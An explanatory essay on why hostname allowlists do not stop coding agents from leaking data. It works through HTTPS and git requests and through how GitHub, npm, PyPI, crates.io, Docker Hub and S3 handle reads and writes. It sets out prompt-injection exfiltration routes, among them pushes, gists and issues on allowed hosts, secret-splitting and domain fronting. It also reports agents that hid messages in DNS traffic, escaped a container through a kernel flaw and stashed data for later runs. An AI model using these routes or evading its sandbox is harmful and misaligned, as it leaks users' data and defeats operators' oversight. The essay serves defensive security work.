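# Why domain-level egress allowlists fail on multi-tenant developer platforms

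## Coding agents, outbound allowlists and shared platforms

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to work on a software project with little supervision. It reads and edits files, runs shell commands and uses the results to choose its next step. Examples include OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. Nobody checks every command beforehand, so operators usually confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network. They often limit network access with a domain allowlist, a list of hostnames the agent may contact; the sandbox blocks all others. The allowlist governs egress, the traffic that leaves the sandbox. The practice has roots in ordinary network security. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) classifies the egress limits in its tests of coding agents as "boundary protection"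 under NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls.

The hosts that developers need most belong to services such as GitHub, where millions of unrelated people keep data. Most of the weaknesses of a domain allowlist arise because it treats each such service as a single destination.

### Why a coding agent can leak data

A coding agent's typical job is small, such as fixing a failing test, upgrading a dependency or opening a pull request (a proposal to merge a change into a repository). In *Tracekit Box*, Ghosh (2026) describes an open-source sandbox for agents and lists what even such a job requires. The agent needs network access to install packages and call its model, credentials (typically a key for the model's API and often a GitHub token), and a way to return its work. Each of these can do damage if misused, and an agent that can read a credential can also send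 it elsewhere.

The agent may also have access to private files, both in the repository and elsewhere. Shell commands in the sandbox of Anthropic's Claude Code can read almost the whole computer, including credential files, unless the user blocks access. OpenAI is stricter with Codex cloud, which runs on OpenAI's servers. According to the company's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex cloud removes configured secrets before the agent starts work, but it leaves the source code because the agent needs it.

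Much of what the agent reads comes from other people. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) lists the places in a working directory where an outsider's text can enter:

- the README, which any contributor can change;
- AGENTS.md, an instruction file that the agent loads automatically;
- skill files, which are prompt templates stored with the project;
- comments in source code;
- the output of commands, including test runners and downloaded scripts.

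Coding agents also read issues and web pages. The language model receives all of this material as text, along with the user's request, and cannot reliably tell whose instructions to obey. An attacker can therefore attempt prompt injection by placing instructions in material the agent reads, so that the agent follows them. *SkillShield* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with the first systematic account of the attack in real applications. It judges the consequences especially serious for coding agents, because a successful injection can delete files or install a backdoor. The added danger comes from shell access, since one unrestricted command can read a secret and send it over the network with all the user's privileges.

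OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the documentation for Codex cloud's network settings, gives an example in which a user asks Codex to fix a GitHub issue. The issue looks like a bug report and includes instructions to run a short script, but the script sends the latest commit to a server that the attacker controls. Running a script from a bug report is normal work for a developer, so the agent's behaviour may not look odd until the data has gone.

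*Silent Egress*, a February 2026 paper, tested an agent built on qwen2.5:7b, an open model with seven billion parameters, on web pages that contained hidden instructions. The experiment covered 16 configurations with 30 runs each. The agent made the outbound request that the attacker wanted in 88 per cent of runs when it fetched the page directly and in 89 per cent when it reached the page through a chain of redirects. It never made the request in 120 control runs with harmless pages, which ties the leak to the injected text and rules out random behaviour by the model. Larger models may resist better, so these rates are not estimates for current products.

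The attacker in this threat model needs only somewhere to put text that the agent will read and somewhere to receive data. An account on a public platform can supply both, so the attacker does not need to break into the sandbox, the network or the platform. Ghosh assumes a worse case, in which everything inside the sandbox is hostile, including the agent and every program it starts. Under this assumption, the network control does not depend on detecting whether somebody has deceived the agent. The assumption also covers agents that misbehave with no attacker present.

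Data theft by this route requires private data, text from outside sources and a way to send data out, all in the same session. An operator can limit the first two, but a coding agent is of little use if it can't see code or read anything written by others. Most of the effort has therefore gone into restricting how the agent can send data out.

### One HTTPS request, step by step

A network control can act only on what it can read, and most of the useful information in an HTTPS request is encrypted. Suppose the agent tries to fetch from its owner's repository on github.com. The sandbox has no direct connection to the internet, so every outbound request must go through an egress proxy, a program outside the sandbox that allows or refuses each one. On Linux, Claude Code blocks direct connections by running commands in a network namespace with no link to the user's network. Ghosh's system does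 so by giving its virtual machine no network card.

**Name lookup.** The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name such as github.com into a numeric address. If the sandboxed program does this lookup itself, it can send data out by encoding it in the name, because the query goes to the DNS servers of whoever owns the domain. Ghosh cites a September 2026 OpenAI report about a research agent whose training sandbox filtered other network traffic but not DNS. The agent hid its messages to an external chatbot in DNS traffic. Leaving lookups to the proxy closes this gap. Ghosh's proxy resolves an allowed name once, refuses private addresses and those of cloud metadata services, and connects to the address it checked, so the name cannot switch to another machine between the check and the connection.

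To reach github.com through the proxy, the client sends a CONNECT request, which asks for a tunnel to that host. According to a draft from the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols, a classic CONNECT request indicates only the target's hostname and port. The proxy compares these with the allowlist and, if they match, connects to github.com and reports success. After that, the HTTP standard, RFC 9110, limits the proxy to "blind forwarding of data, in both directions", as quoted in *METHOD-CONNECT*, a page from an HTTP compliance test suite.

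**TLS handshake.** The client and server now set up encryption with Transport Layer Security (TLS). The client's first message, the ClientHello, normally includes the server's name unencrypted, because one machine may serve many sites and must pick the right certificate. The server proves its identity and both sides derive keys, after which the proxy cannot read the traffic. The proxy can still check that the name in the ClientHello matches the name in the CONNECT request, as Ghosh's proxy does. However, a client can give an allowed name in both places and a different one inside the encrypted request. Some shared infrastructure will then route the request to the second host, a technique known as domain fronting, which a proxy cannot detect without decrypting the traffic.

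The client sends the HTTP request only at this point. The request consists of a method such as GET or POST, a path, headers and often a body. On GitHub, the path to a repository begins with the account and repository names. The headers usually include the credential, and the body holds whatever the client is uploading.

| Part of the exchange | Plain tunnel | With TLS termination |
|---|---|---|
| Hostname and port in the CONNECT request | readable | readable |
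| Server name in the ClientHello | readable, unless the client encrypts it | readable |
| Amount and timing of traffic | readable | readable |
| HTTP method | hidden | readable |
| Path | hidden | readable |
| Headers, including the credential | hidden | readable |
| Body | hidden | readable |

The right-hand column depends on TLS termination, in which the proxy decrypts a request, inspects it and encrypts it again. The proxy poses as github.com to the client and opens a second encrypted connection to the real github.com. The client accepts this only if the sandbox trusts the proxy's certificate authority. Some programs fail because they accept only a certificate they already know. Docker's *Network policies*, documentation for an earlier version of its agent sandboxes, describes termination as the default and a bypass for such programs. Bypassed traffic goes through a plain tunnel, where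 the proxy still enforces the hostname and port but cannot detect domain fronting or add credentials. Termination also adds operational overhead, so some operators are reluctant to use it everywhere. Ghosh's proxy by default decrypts only connections to hosts for which it holds a secret.

A proxy can decrypt traffic and still filter it only by domain. Docker's earlier proxy terminated TLS and filtered this way. Claude Code has an experimental setting that terminates TLS so that its proxy can insert credentials, but Anthropic states that the setting adds no content filtering. An operator who wants to allow downloads and refuse uploads needs a proxy that can read each request's method and path, and rules that filter on them.

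### What current products allow

In an OpenAI Codex cloud task, setup scripts first install dependencies with full internet access. The agent then runs, offline by default. A user who turns on internet access for the agent can choose an empty allowlist, a preset called "Common dependencies" or the whole internet, and can also restrict requests to certain HTTP methods. The preset has about seventy entries, including github.com, githubusercontent.com, npmjs.org and azure.com. On a developer's own machine, Codex also runs commands without network access by default.

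OpenAI applies a tighter policy to its own staff's use of Codex. It maintains a managed list of expected destinations and a list of blocked ones, and the agent needs approval to reach an unfamiliar domain (OpenAI, 2026). The sample configuration allows a Microsoft login host and OpenAI's own domains, and blocks pastebin.com, where anyone can post text.

GitHub enables a firewall and a recommended allowlist by default for Copilot cloud agent, and cites the risk of data exfiltration (moving data to where an unauthorised party can read it) as a reason for limiting access. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that made the request. The firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, not setup steps or Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which connect an agent to outside tools. GitHub's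 *Copilot-Zulassungslistenreferenz*, the German edition of its list of hosts, includes every subdomain of githubusercontent.com, the npm registry and a package host under azure.com. Most entries are hostnames alone, but a few also specify a path.

Claude Code has two different arrangements. One is a sandbox on the user's own machine, which is off until the user enables it and starts with an empty allowlist. In the ordinary interactive mode, Claude Code asks for approval the first time a command needs a new domain, and the user can allow the domain for the session or permanently. An administrator can instead have new domains blocked without asking. The built-in proxy allows or blocks a connection based on the hostname the client supplies, and by default it doesn't decrypt TLS traffic. As with Copilot, the sandbox has gaps by design. It covers shell commands, but Claude Code's own web-fetching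 tool and local MCP servers run outside it.

Claude Code's cloud sessions start from a long list instead. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes four levels of access (None, Trusted, Full and Custom), with Trusted as the default. The Trusted list has about two hundred entries, including github.com, gist.github.com, storage.googleapis.com and a wildcard for every subdomain of amazonaws.com, the domain of Amazon's cloud services. GitHub's gists are a service for posting text, as is pastebin.com, which OpenAI blocks. Anthropic also sends GitHub operations through a separate proxy that permits pushes only to the session's current branch and confines API requests to repositories attached to the session.

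Docker runs each agent in its own small virtual machine and asks the user to choose a policy at first start. Docker's *Policies* lists three policies: Open, Balanced and Locked Down. Balanced blocks everything except a baseline list of AI providers' APIs, package managers, code hosts, container registries and common cloud services. Locked Down blocks even the API of the agent's own model until the user allows it. The earlier version allowed all internet traffic except to private networks and similar addresses.

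The same hosts recur across allowlists because developers use the same tools. The preset list for Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services, repeats long runs of Codex's entries in the same order.

### Shared platforms and the vendors' warnings

Codex's preset list includes some hosts with a single publisher and others with many. Only one project publishes software at nodejs.org, so trusting the host roughly means trusting the project. The same isn't true of github.com, where anyone can open an account and create repositories, whose files are publicly available through githubusercontent.com. Any registered user can publish a package through npmjs.org, and subdomains of azure.com serve the projects and packages of Microsoft's many cloud customers.

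These are multi-tenant platforms, where many unrelated customers keep data behind shared hostnames. A tenant is one customer's account, organisation, repository owner or storage bucket on such a platform. A particular tenant may be untrustworthy even if the company that runs the platform is trustworthy.

An agent with access to github.com can fetch from its owner's repository, push (upload commits) to that repository, fetch from a stranger's repository, or push to an attacker's. The owner wants the first two, may well need the third and must prevent the fourth, but a domain-level allowlist can't distinguish them because all four requests go to github.com.

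The vendors know this, though some say so more plainly than others. OpenAI advises users to allow only trusted resources and the minimum access a task requires, but it doesn't single out any host. GitHub concedes that sophisticated attacks may get past its firewall and warns against treating it as a comprehensive security solution. Anthropic warns that allowing broad domains such as github.com "can create paths for data exfiltration" and says users are responsible for allowing only trusted domains. In its earlier documentation, Docker gave the same warning and explained that agents could exfiltrate data through user-generated content on such domains.

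In its current documentation, Docker still includes a shorter version of the warning, telling users to allow only domains they trust with their data. A few lines above, under "Common patterns", the rule it recommends for installing packages allows github.com.

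## What a rule about hostnames can and cannot decide

A domain allowlist gives the same answer to all four requests on github.com because of the kind of rule it is, however carefully somebody has chosen the entries. To see why, it helps to write a request as a tuple of the parts that matter for security:

r = (host, method, path, credential, body)

A domain rule depends on the host and ignores the other four.

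A control that filters system calls has even less information than a hostname rule. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which describes a system that approves or refuses an agent's system calls, notes that a network request at this level is only a connection to a numeric address and port. Installing a package and sending data to an attacker both appear as a connection to port 443. The system therefore routes all traffic through a proxy, where it uses the method, URL and body to decide whether to allow each request.

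### When a domain rule can be free of error

A domain rule is a function D that assigns "allow" or "refuse" to each host. Its result for a request r is D(host(r)), so any two requests to the same host get the same result.

For a given task, let N be the set of requests the work needs and F the set the operator must refuse. The rule makes an error whenever it refuses a request in N or allows one in F. Requests in neither set don't count. An error-free domain rule exists exactly when no host receives requests from both sets, and the proof is short:

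- Suppose no host receives both kinds. The operator allows every host that appears in N and refuses the rest. All the needed requests pass, and every request in F goes to a host outside N, so the rule refuses it.
- Suppose some host receives a needed request and a forbidden one. If D allows the host, the forbidden request passes. If D refuses the host, the needed request fails.

This limit applies however long the allowlist is. Adding a blocklist doesn't help, because it also matches only on the host. A wildcard is even coarser, because it treats every host under a suffix the same way. Asking the user doesn't help either if the answer applies to the whole host, as it does in Claude Code.

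The same reasoning applies to finer controls, with "host" replaced by whatever the control can read. A rule on host and path can be free of error only if no combination of host and path receives both kinds of request. Each extra part of the request that the control reads splits the requests into smaller groups, so the best possible rule may improve and can't get worse, though somebody still has to write that rule correctly.

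This is hard because N and F change with the task. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model by reinforcement learning, gives an example from exercises in which an agent must repair software written in Go. The public server for Go modules also supplies later commits of the same repository, which may contain the fix, and copies of the project under other owners carry the same version tags. Fetching such a copy is harmless in ordinary work, but in these exercises it lets the agent copy the answer, so the operator has to block it. *Avalon-M1* concludes that "a policy has to be written against the task, not just the host".

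### Four requests to github.com

Suppose an agent is fixing a bug in its owner's project and needs a library from a stranger's repository. An attacker has planted instructions in an issue, telling the agent to push the project's private files to a repository the attacker controls.

| Request to github.com | What the owner wants | If the list includes github.com | If the list omits github.com |
|---|---|---|---|
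| Fetch from the owner's repository | allow | allowed | refused (error) |
| Push to the owner's repository | allow | allowed | refused (error) |
| Fetch from a stranger's repository | allow | allowed | refused (error) |
| Push to an attacker's repository | refuse | allowed (error) | refused |

The requests have different paths, and the two pushes usually carry different credentials because the attacker's repository accepts pushes only from accounts with write access. Neither difference affects a domain rule's verdict. The operator can get the verdicts in either of the two rightmost columns, but no domain rule produces the column the owner wants.

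Leaving github.com off the list produces three errors and including it produces one, but the errors are not equally harmful. A refused fetch interrupts the work, while the push to the attacker may give away the whole project. Operators still tend to include the host, because they see the harm from omitting it the first time the agent fetches anything, but see the harm from including it only after an attack, if at all. Even the strict "high" environment that Davidovich and colleagues derived from the NIST controls allows github.com. Its list is adapted from the default one for Claude Code's cloud sessions.

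### What an allowlist does stop

An allowlist works well when the attacker's server has its own hostname. The clearest evidence comes from *Silent Egress*, in which a small model usually obeyed instructions hidden in web pages. In the main experiment, the user asked the agent to summarise a page, and the text available to the model included a secret. In 95 per cent of the successful attacks, the agent's visible answer looked normal, so a check on that answer would have missed them.

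A second experiment compared defences, with 30 runs for each. The agent directly fetched a page with the hidden instructions in its body. With no defence, a request reached the attacker's server in every run. Telling the model in its system prompt to ignore instructions from web content reduced the rate to 67 per cent. Marking the web content as untrusted made no difference on its own, but the two measures together reduced the rate to 57 per cent.

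With a strict allowlist of four domains, the rate was zero. The agent still tried to contact the attacker in all 30 runs, so the allowlist had not made the model less susceptible to the injected text. It worked because the check took place outside the model, where that text had no influence. The zero is also more reliable than a result from 30 runs would normally be, because a strict comparison of names refuses an unlisted host every time.

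This protection doesn't require anyone to recognise the secret. In other runs, the hidden instructions told the agent to split the secret into four pieces and send each separately. The share of runs in which the first request contained sensitive data fell from 97 to 26 per cent, which makes the leak harder to detect with a filter that inspects requests one at a time. An allowlist blocks all four pieces if they go to an unlisted host.

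### An attacker with an account on a listed host

*Silent Egress* used an allowlist of three hosts belonging to an invented company, plus example.com. The attacker's domain was clearly outside any reasonable list. This setup ensured that no host received both needed and forbidden requests, which is the condition for an error-free hostname rule.

Now suppose the attacker collects the data through an account on a listed host, while the model, injected text, secret and proxy all stay the same. The rule now returns "allow", and if the agent makes the same 30 attempts, all 30 succeed. The result of zero applies only to attackers who need their own host, and an attacker with a GitHub account doesn't need one.

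*Silent Egress* warns that allowlists are harder to use in practice. It mentions attackers who compromise a legitimate domain, take over an abandoned subdomain or misuse a redirect on a trusted site. These attacks all depend on a flaw in somebody's systems, whereas anyone can open an account on a public platform without one. In *ceLLMate*, a sandbox for agents that operate a web browser, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) assume roughly this kind of attacker, who doesn't control github.com but may control the title and description of an issue there.

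Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested a closely related case, in which the secret goes to a service that the rule approves. One of their tasks asked an agent to upload a status report, and injected text told it to send a file of secrets to the same service. The researchers recorded what arrived at two local servers, one approved and one not, and whether the agent changed protected files. Their pilot had 110 runs, of which these four arrangements account for 88:

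| Control | Attack runs with harm (of 14) | Harmless tasks completed (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 8 |
| Guard that checks destinations and protected files | 2 | 8 |
| Sandbox with no network | 0 | 6 |
| Guard and sandbox, with a program outside that sends approved requests | 2 | 8 |

Without any control, three of the seven harmful runs sent the secret to the unapproved server, two sent it to the approved one, and two changed protected files. The guard prevented all of these except the two leaks to the approved server. Cutting off the network stopped those as well, but it also stopped the legitimate uploads. When the researchers restored the uploads, the leaks came back, because both used the same permission.

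A larger set of 300 runs gave a similar result. The secret leaked in six of the 36 attack runs without controls, twice to the unapproved server, and in four of 36 with the guard. With network access disabled, all 12 harmless runs that needed it failed. The researchers conclude that permission to contact a destination does not amount to permission to send it any particular data.

These small experiments used one locally run model and tasks the researchers wrote themselves, so the rates may not hold elsewhere. The approved server represented the service itself and had no separate account for an attacker. On a shared platform, the same rule would let the data through to an attacker's account, where the attacker could read it.

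The experiments also show that a control can inspect the relevant part of a request and still allow a leak. Singh and Srinivasa added a check that refused any upload containing a complete line from the file of secrets. It stopped both leaks in the pilot, but two of 36 attack runs in the larger set still leaked because the agent sent the secret value without the label at the start of its line.

Researchers who build containment systems have had to accept this limit or change their controls. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) presents SplitBench, a framework that keeps coding agents from cheating on benchmarks. Its proxy allows only the domains on a task's list and refuses a connection whose TLS server name points elsewhere. Allowing a domain still gives the agent access to the whole service, and the paper's guarantees don't cover misuse of an allowed service. For example, an agent could leave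 data on the service for a later run to collect, as agents reportedly did with a package mirror.

The paper attributes this to a "semantic gap" between the destinations a proxy admits and the particular operations a task needs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an allowlist as a "capability grant", a view the company adopted after a prompt injection led its Cowork agent to upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. On this view, listing a domain grants every function that anyone can reach through it. An operator reviewing a list would then ask what a stranger could do with each host, as well as whether the company behind it is reputable.

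### A wrong rule and a badly enforced one

Data can leak through an allowlist because the rule permits the harmful request, or because the proxy fails to stop a request that the rule forbids. The push to an attacker's repository is a leak of the first kind, because the proxy enforces the rule correctly. Domain fronting and the flaws researchers have found in sandbox proxies belong to the second kind, because they let traffic reach a host that the rule excludes.

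*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, links the two causes to two old principles of computer security. Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task needs, and an administrator violates it by writing an overly permissive policy. Complete mediation means checking every request against the policy, and a developer violates it by introducing a bug into the checker. The paper adds that enforcing a policy doesn't show that the policy matches what people intended, and it treats verifying that match as an open research problem.

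If a leak would still happen through a proxy with no bugs, a better proxy won't prevent it unless the rule changes too. *Who Grades the Agent?* makes the same point about sandboxes. Replacing a container with a small virtual machine would enforce the boundaries more reliably, but it wouldn't stop any attack that uses access the benchmark itself grants. A good rule can't make up for weak enforcement either. In an incident at OpenAI, agents exploited a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to act outside their container, and no list of permitted destinations prevents that.

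The two problems are easy to confuse because they can appear together. In its documentation for Claude Code's sandbox, Anthropic warns about broad domains and then immediately about domain fronting. For stronger guarantees, it suggests a custom proxy that terminates TLS and inspects the traffic. Such a proxy can stop domain fronting by confirming that the encrypted request names the permitted host, but if it checks nothing else, all four requests to github.com still pass.

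### The precedent in web browsers

Web developers ran into a similar problem with host lists about a decade ago. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script to run in another site's page, where it can act with the visitor's access. Content Security Policy (CSP) is a browser feature meant to limit the damage. A site sends the browser a list of hosts its pages may load scripts from, and the browser blocks scripts from anywhere else.

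The approach assumes that a listed host serves only safe scripts. Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) tested this assumption in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* on 26,011 distinct policies from about 1.68 million hosts in a Google search index. They looked for two things on listed hosts that an attacker could misuse: data services that let the requester choose part of the script they return, and copies of AngularJS, a programming library that can run instructions placed in a page. Neither endangers the host that serves it, so the host's owner has little reason to remove it.

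The researchers found 194,908 domains with such data services and 101,330 with the library, and compared them with the hosts in the policies. Of all the policies, 75.81 per cent listed at least one unsafe host. Among the 2,437 strictest, which avoided obvious mistakes such as allowing scripts from anywhere, the share was 41.65 per cent. Fourteen of the 15 hosts that sites listed most often for scripts hosted something unsafe, though two of them were dangerous only if the policy also allowed a risky way of running code.

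The paper is better known for its finding that an attacker could easily bypass 94.72 per cent of policies. That figure counts all causes, including mistakes unrelated to hosts, such as allowing scripts written directly into the page, so 75.81 per cent is the better measure of how often the lists themselves failed. Both figures are lower bounds because the automated checks couldn't find every weakness.

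Longer lists were less safe, because a single unsafe host can defeat a policy. The median policy listed 12 hosts, and the researchers could bypass 94.8 per cent of policies of that length. Cleaning up the most popular hosts would have helped little, since 66 per cent of all policies would still have been open to attack after the unsafe material was removed from the ten worst.

These percentages don't predict how often an agent's allowlist will fail, because CSP controls the code coming into a page, while an egress rule controls the data leaving a sandbox. The unsafe material on the script hosts was also mostly a side effect of convenience, whereas accepting uploads from strangers is GitHub's business. In both cases, though, the rule allows or blocks a whole host when the danger comes from particular things on it.

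CSP later let sites list paths as well as hosts, but browsers had to relax the path check after redirects to protect users' privacy, and attackers could exploit the exception. Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended replacing host lists for scripts with random values that attackers can't guess. The site marks each approved script with a new value each time the page loads, and the browser runs only scripts with the right value.

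The team tried both methods on Google Maps Activities, an application with four million monthly users. Its list of hosts and paths needed five major changes during 2015 and grew to 15 long entries, at least one of which was still unsafe. After they switched to random values, the policy needed no further changes before the paper appeared.

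## Why reading and writing use the same hosts

PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, uses different hostnames for downloads and uploads. An operator can allow the download hosts but not the upload host, so that the agent can install packages but not publish them. This doesn't work for GitHub, because fetches and pushes go to the same host. A domain rule can separate reading from writing only if the platform uses different hosts for each, and even platforms that do the same job differ in this.

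### Git over HTTPS

Git, the version-control program whose repositories GitHub hosts, can transfer data over HTTP using two protocols. With the "dumb" protocol, the client downloads the repository's files from an ordinary web server with GET requests. The "smart" protocol requires git-specific software on the server, and github.com uses it for clones, fetches and pushes.

According to Git's documentation, a client using the smart protocol adds a different ending to the repository's URL for each request.

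| Step | Fetch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| First request | GET info/refs, naming the service git-upload-pack | GET info/refs, naming the service git-receive-pack |
| Server's reply | the repository's branches and tags, each with an object ID | the same |
| Second request | POST to git-upload-pack, listing the commits the client wants and those it has | POST to git-receive-pack, listing the branches to change, followed by the new data |
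| Server's reply | the data the client lacks | a report on the changes |

The service names describe what the server does. It uploads a pack, a compressed bundle of commits and files, during a fetch and receives one during a push.

Fetches and pushes both begin with the reference listing because the data to send depends on what the other side already has. During a fetch, the client may send several POST requests before it and the server find commits in common, and the server then sends only what is missing. During a push, the client sends each branch's old and new commit IDs and the pack in the same request body. When fetching, current versions of git request the list of branches with an extra POST to git-upload-pack, but the host and paths stay the same.

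A fetch and a push to one repository therefore share a host, a sequence of methods (GET, then POST) and most of a path. They differ in the service name and the direction the pack travels. In a plain tunnel, the proxy can't read the service name, and the byte counts in each direction don't reliably show whether the client is fetching or pushing. In the documented exchange, the client's first POST in a fetch lists up to 32 commits it already has, at 50 bytes each, so an ordinary fetch may send about 1,600 bytes before compression, and a push containing only an access token can be just as small.

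### GitHub's APIs, gists and raw files

An agent can also change a repository without using git. In NVIDIA's tutorial *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, a user asks Claude Code, running in the company's OpenShell sandbox, to push a short script. The sandbox's default policy allows only reads from GitHub. In the sample log, the proxy refuses a PUT request to api.github.com that would have created the file through GitHub's REST API. If the agent tries a git push instead, the proxy refuses a request to github.com.

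In a REST API, each resource has its own address and the HTTP method determines the operation. A GET request to a file's address on api.github.com reads the file, and a PUT request to the same address writes it. A build script that looks up a project's latest release also uses this host, so an operator may have to allow the host for a build that only reads.

GitHub's other interface, the GraphQL API, has a single address for almost everything. The request body contains either a query, which reads data, or a mutation, which changes it. Both are POST requests to the same path on api.github.com, according to GitHub's *Forming calls with GraphQL*. Its worked example uses a query to find an issue and a mutation to add an emoji reaction to it. Only the request bodies show which one reads and which one writes, so a rule based on paths can't allow one and block the other either.

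An agent can write text outside a repository's code by creating issues and gists, both through REST API POST requests to api.github.com. An issue can be easier to misuse than a push, because any GitHub user can normally open an issue on a public repository, while a push needs write access. If the agent holds a token with broad enough permissions, the attacker may not need to supply another. A gist belongs to the account that creates it, and anyone can read a public gist. Leaving gist.github.com off the allowlist doesn't stop an agent from creating one, since the request goes to api.github.com. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), a guide from a security company, names public repositories and gists as places where an agent under prompt injection could upload a user's data.

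Among GitHub's commonly listed hosts, raw.githubusercontent.com is the exception. It serves individual files from repositories but takes no ordinary uploads, because changes to those files go through github.com or api.github.com. An operator whose agent only has to read a few public files can list this host and omit the other two. But git can't clone a repository from it, so a build that fetches dependencies with git still needs github.com. Reading is also risky, because PromptArmor warns that an attacker can use content on GitHub to send further instructions to an agent that has already followed the first ones.

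### Registries that install and publish on one host

Almost every coding task may need to install a package, but few need to publish one. If a registry used separate hosts for installing and publishing, operators could allow the first and block the second, but three of the largest registries don't offer separate hosts.

The npm client, which installs JavaScript packages, requests a package's metadata from registry.npmjs.org and then downloads its archive. To publish a version, it sends a PUT request to the package's address on the same registry, with the archive in the body. Some read requests also have a body, such as the check for security advisories, which sends the registry a list of packages and their versions.

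npm's API reference also describes staged publishing, in which a client uploads a version with a POST request and a maintainer must approve it, using two-factor authentication, before others can install it. This helps to protect a package's users from a malicious release. It does little against exfiltration, because maintainers can download the staged archive before they approve it. If the package belongs to the attacker, the attacker is the maintainer and can read the data at that point. The package doesn't have to exist beforehand either, since staging a first version creates it.

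RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, works similarly. According to its API guide, a client publishes a package with a POST request to rubygems.org, and an existing package's metadata gives a download address on the same host.

Docker Hub distributes container images, which are packaged file systems that programs can run in. An image consists of layers and a manifest that lists them. Docker's *Registry API 2* describes the steps for a pull, which downloads an image:

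1. The client gets a token for the repository from auth.docker.io. A public image needs a token but no account.
2. It fetches the manifest from registry-1.docker.io with a GET request.
3. It checks for each layer with a HEAD request and downloads it with a GET request.

To push an image, the client asks the same server for a token that permits pushing as well as pulling. It uses HEAD requests to check which layers the registry lacks, uploads those with POST and PUT requests, and sends the manifest with a final PUT. It can also split a large layer into chunks and send each in a PATCH request. These registry requests all go first to registry-1.docker.io, so a domain rule that permits pulls also permits pushes.

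The sample script for a pull follows redirects when it downloads a layer, so the registry can deliver the data from another host. But the client still has to fetch the manifest from registry-1.docker.io, which also accepts pushes. A domain rule can allow pulls and block pushes only if every step of the download avoids the hosts that accept uploads.

### Registries with a separate upload host

PyPI uses different hosts for installing and publishing packages. An installer reads the package index on pypi.org, which links to files on files.pythonhosted.org, as the sample index in PyPI's *Legacy API* shows. Publishing tools upload files in POST requests to upload.pypi.org, according to PyPI's *Upload API*. An agent with no reason to publish needs only the first two hosts, so a hostname allowlist can allow installing and block publishing.

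A wildcard for every subdomain of pypi.org undoes this separation, because it also allows upload.pypi.org. NVIDIA's sample policy avoids the problem by listing pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org by their exact names. The preset list for Codex cloud includes pypi.org and pythonhosted.org, but OpenAI's documentation doesn't state whether an entry covers subdomains. Listing pythonhosted.org is of little use for installing packages unless it covers files.pythonhosted.org, which suggests that subdomains match. But the preset also lists packages.microsoft.com alongside microsoft.com, which would be redundant if they did. If subdomains do match, the agent can reach PyPI's upload host, and the separation is lost unless the user also restricts HTTP methods.

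The Rust language's registry, crates.io, moved downloads and publishing to separate hosts more recently. Until March 2024, every download went through the same API that handles publishing. When the API was slow, downloads were slow too, and this woke the team's on-call staff more often than any other problem. Users outside North America also had to wait for responses from distant servers. Bieniek (2024) announced for the team that from 12 March, Cargo, Rust's package manager, would download packages directly from static.crates.io. That host is on a content delivery network (CDN), which keeps copies of files in many places so that users can download them from nearby.

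Cargo still publishes packages to the public registry through the API on crates.io, using the PUT request described in Rust's *Web API*. It reads the package index from index.crates.io and downloads packages from static.crates.io. An operator can allow those two hosts and omit crates.io, so that an agent can install Rust packages but not publish them.

Omitting crates.io from the allowlist can break old tools. The previous download addresses on that host still work, and Bieniek noted that some build systems other than Cargo were constructing those addresses themselves. Cargo can also read the index as a git repository on github.com, and a project set up this way needs access to a host that handles both reading and writing.

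### Object storage

Amazon S3, Google Cloud Storage and Azure Blob Storage are object storage services. They keep files, called objects, in containers that Amazon and Google call buckets. Builds may download compilers, datasets or cached results from these services, often through a link in another project's installation script.

A client reads an object with a GET request and can write it with a PUT request to the same address, so both requests go to the same hostname. The service checks a different permission for each. On S3, for example, reading requires s3:GetObject and writing requires s3:PutObject.

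A bucket's owner can let everyone read its objects but allow only certain accounts to write them. If an agent without write permission tries to upload to that bucket, the storage service rejects the upload, but only after the request has left the sandbox. The allowlist doesn't cause the rejection, and its operator can't rely on that rejection when someone else controls the bucket's permissions.

Many builds need one particular bucket, and PromptArmor advises operators to list its exact hostname instead of a wildcard. This reduces the number of buckets the agent can reach, but it doesn't make the remaining bucket read-only, because the same entry allows both GET and PUT requests.

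### The hosts compared

The table covers the usual ways of uploading data. Some of the download hosts also have account pages or other functions, which an operator would need to check separately.

| Host | Read that a build may need | Write reachable there | Can hostnames alone separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| github.com | clone or fetch a repository | push to a repository | no |
| api.github.com | look up releases, files and issues | write files, open issues, create gists | no |
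| raw.githubusercontent.com | download single files | no ordinary upload | yes, but git can't clone from it |
| registry.npmjs.org | install JavaScript packages | publish or stage a package | no |
| pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org | install Python packages | no package upload; this uses upload.pypi.org | yes |
| index.crates.io and static.crates.io | install Rust packages | no publishing; this uses crates.io | yes |
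| rubygems.org | install Ruby packages | publish a package | no |
| registry-1.docker.io | pull container images | push container images | no |
| a storage bucket's host | download objects | upload objects | no |

### Separation as a design choice

Package registries don't have to use the same host for uploads and downloads. *Upload 2.0 API for Python Package Indexes* (Warsaw, Stufft and Durbin, 2022), a proposed standard, would let each index's operator choose the upload address. Its two examples are a separate upload host and a path on the index's main host. The proposal was still a draft in July 2026, but PyPI already uses both arrangements. According to the source code of Hatch, a publishing tool from the Python Packaging Authority (PyPA), PyPI's main registry has a separate upload host, while its test registry accepts uploads on test.pypi.org itself.

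The change at crates.io required very little from users. Rust's *Index Format* describes a configuration file in each registry's index that gives one address for downloads and another for the API. The sample file there still has both addresses on crates.io, as they were before the change. When the team changed the download address in the real file, Cargo began using the new host without an update. The API address is optional, and without it Cargo can install packages from a registry but can't publish to it.

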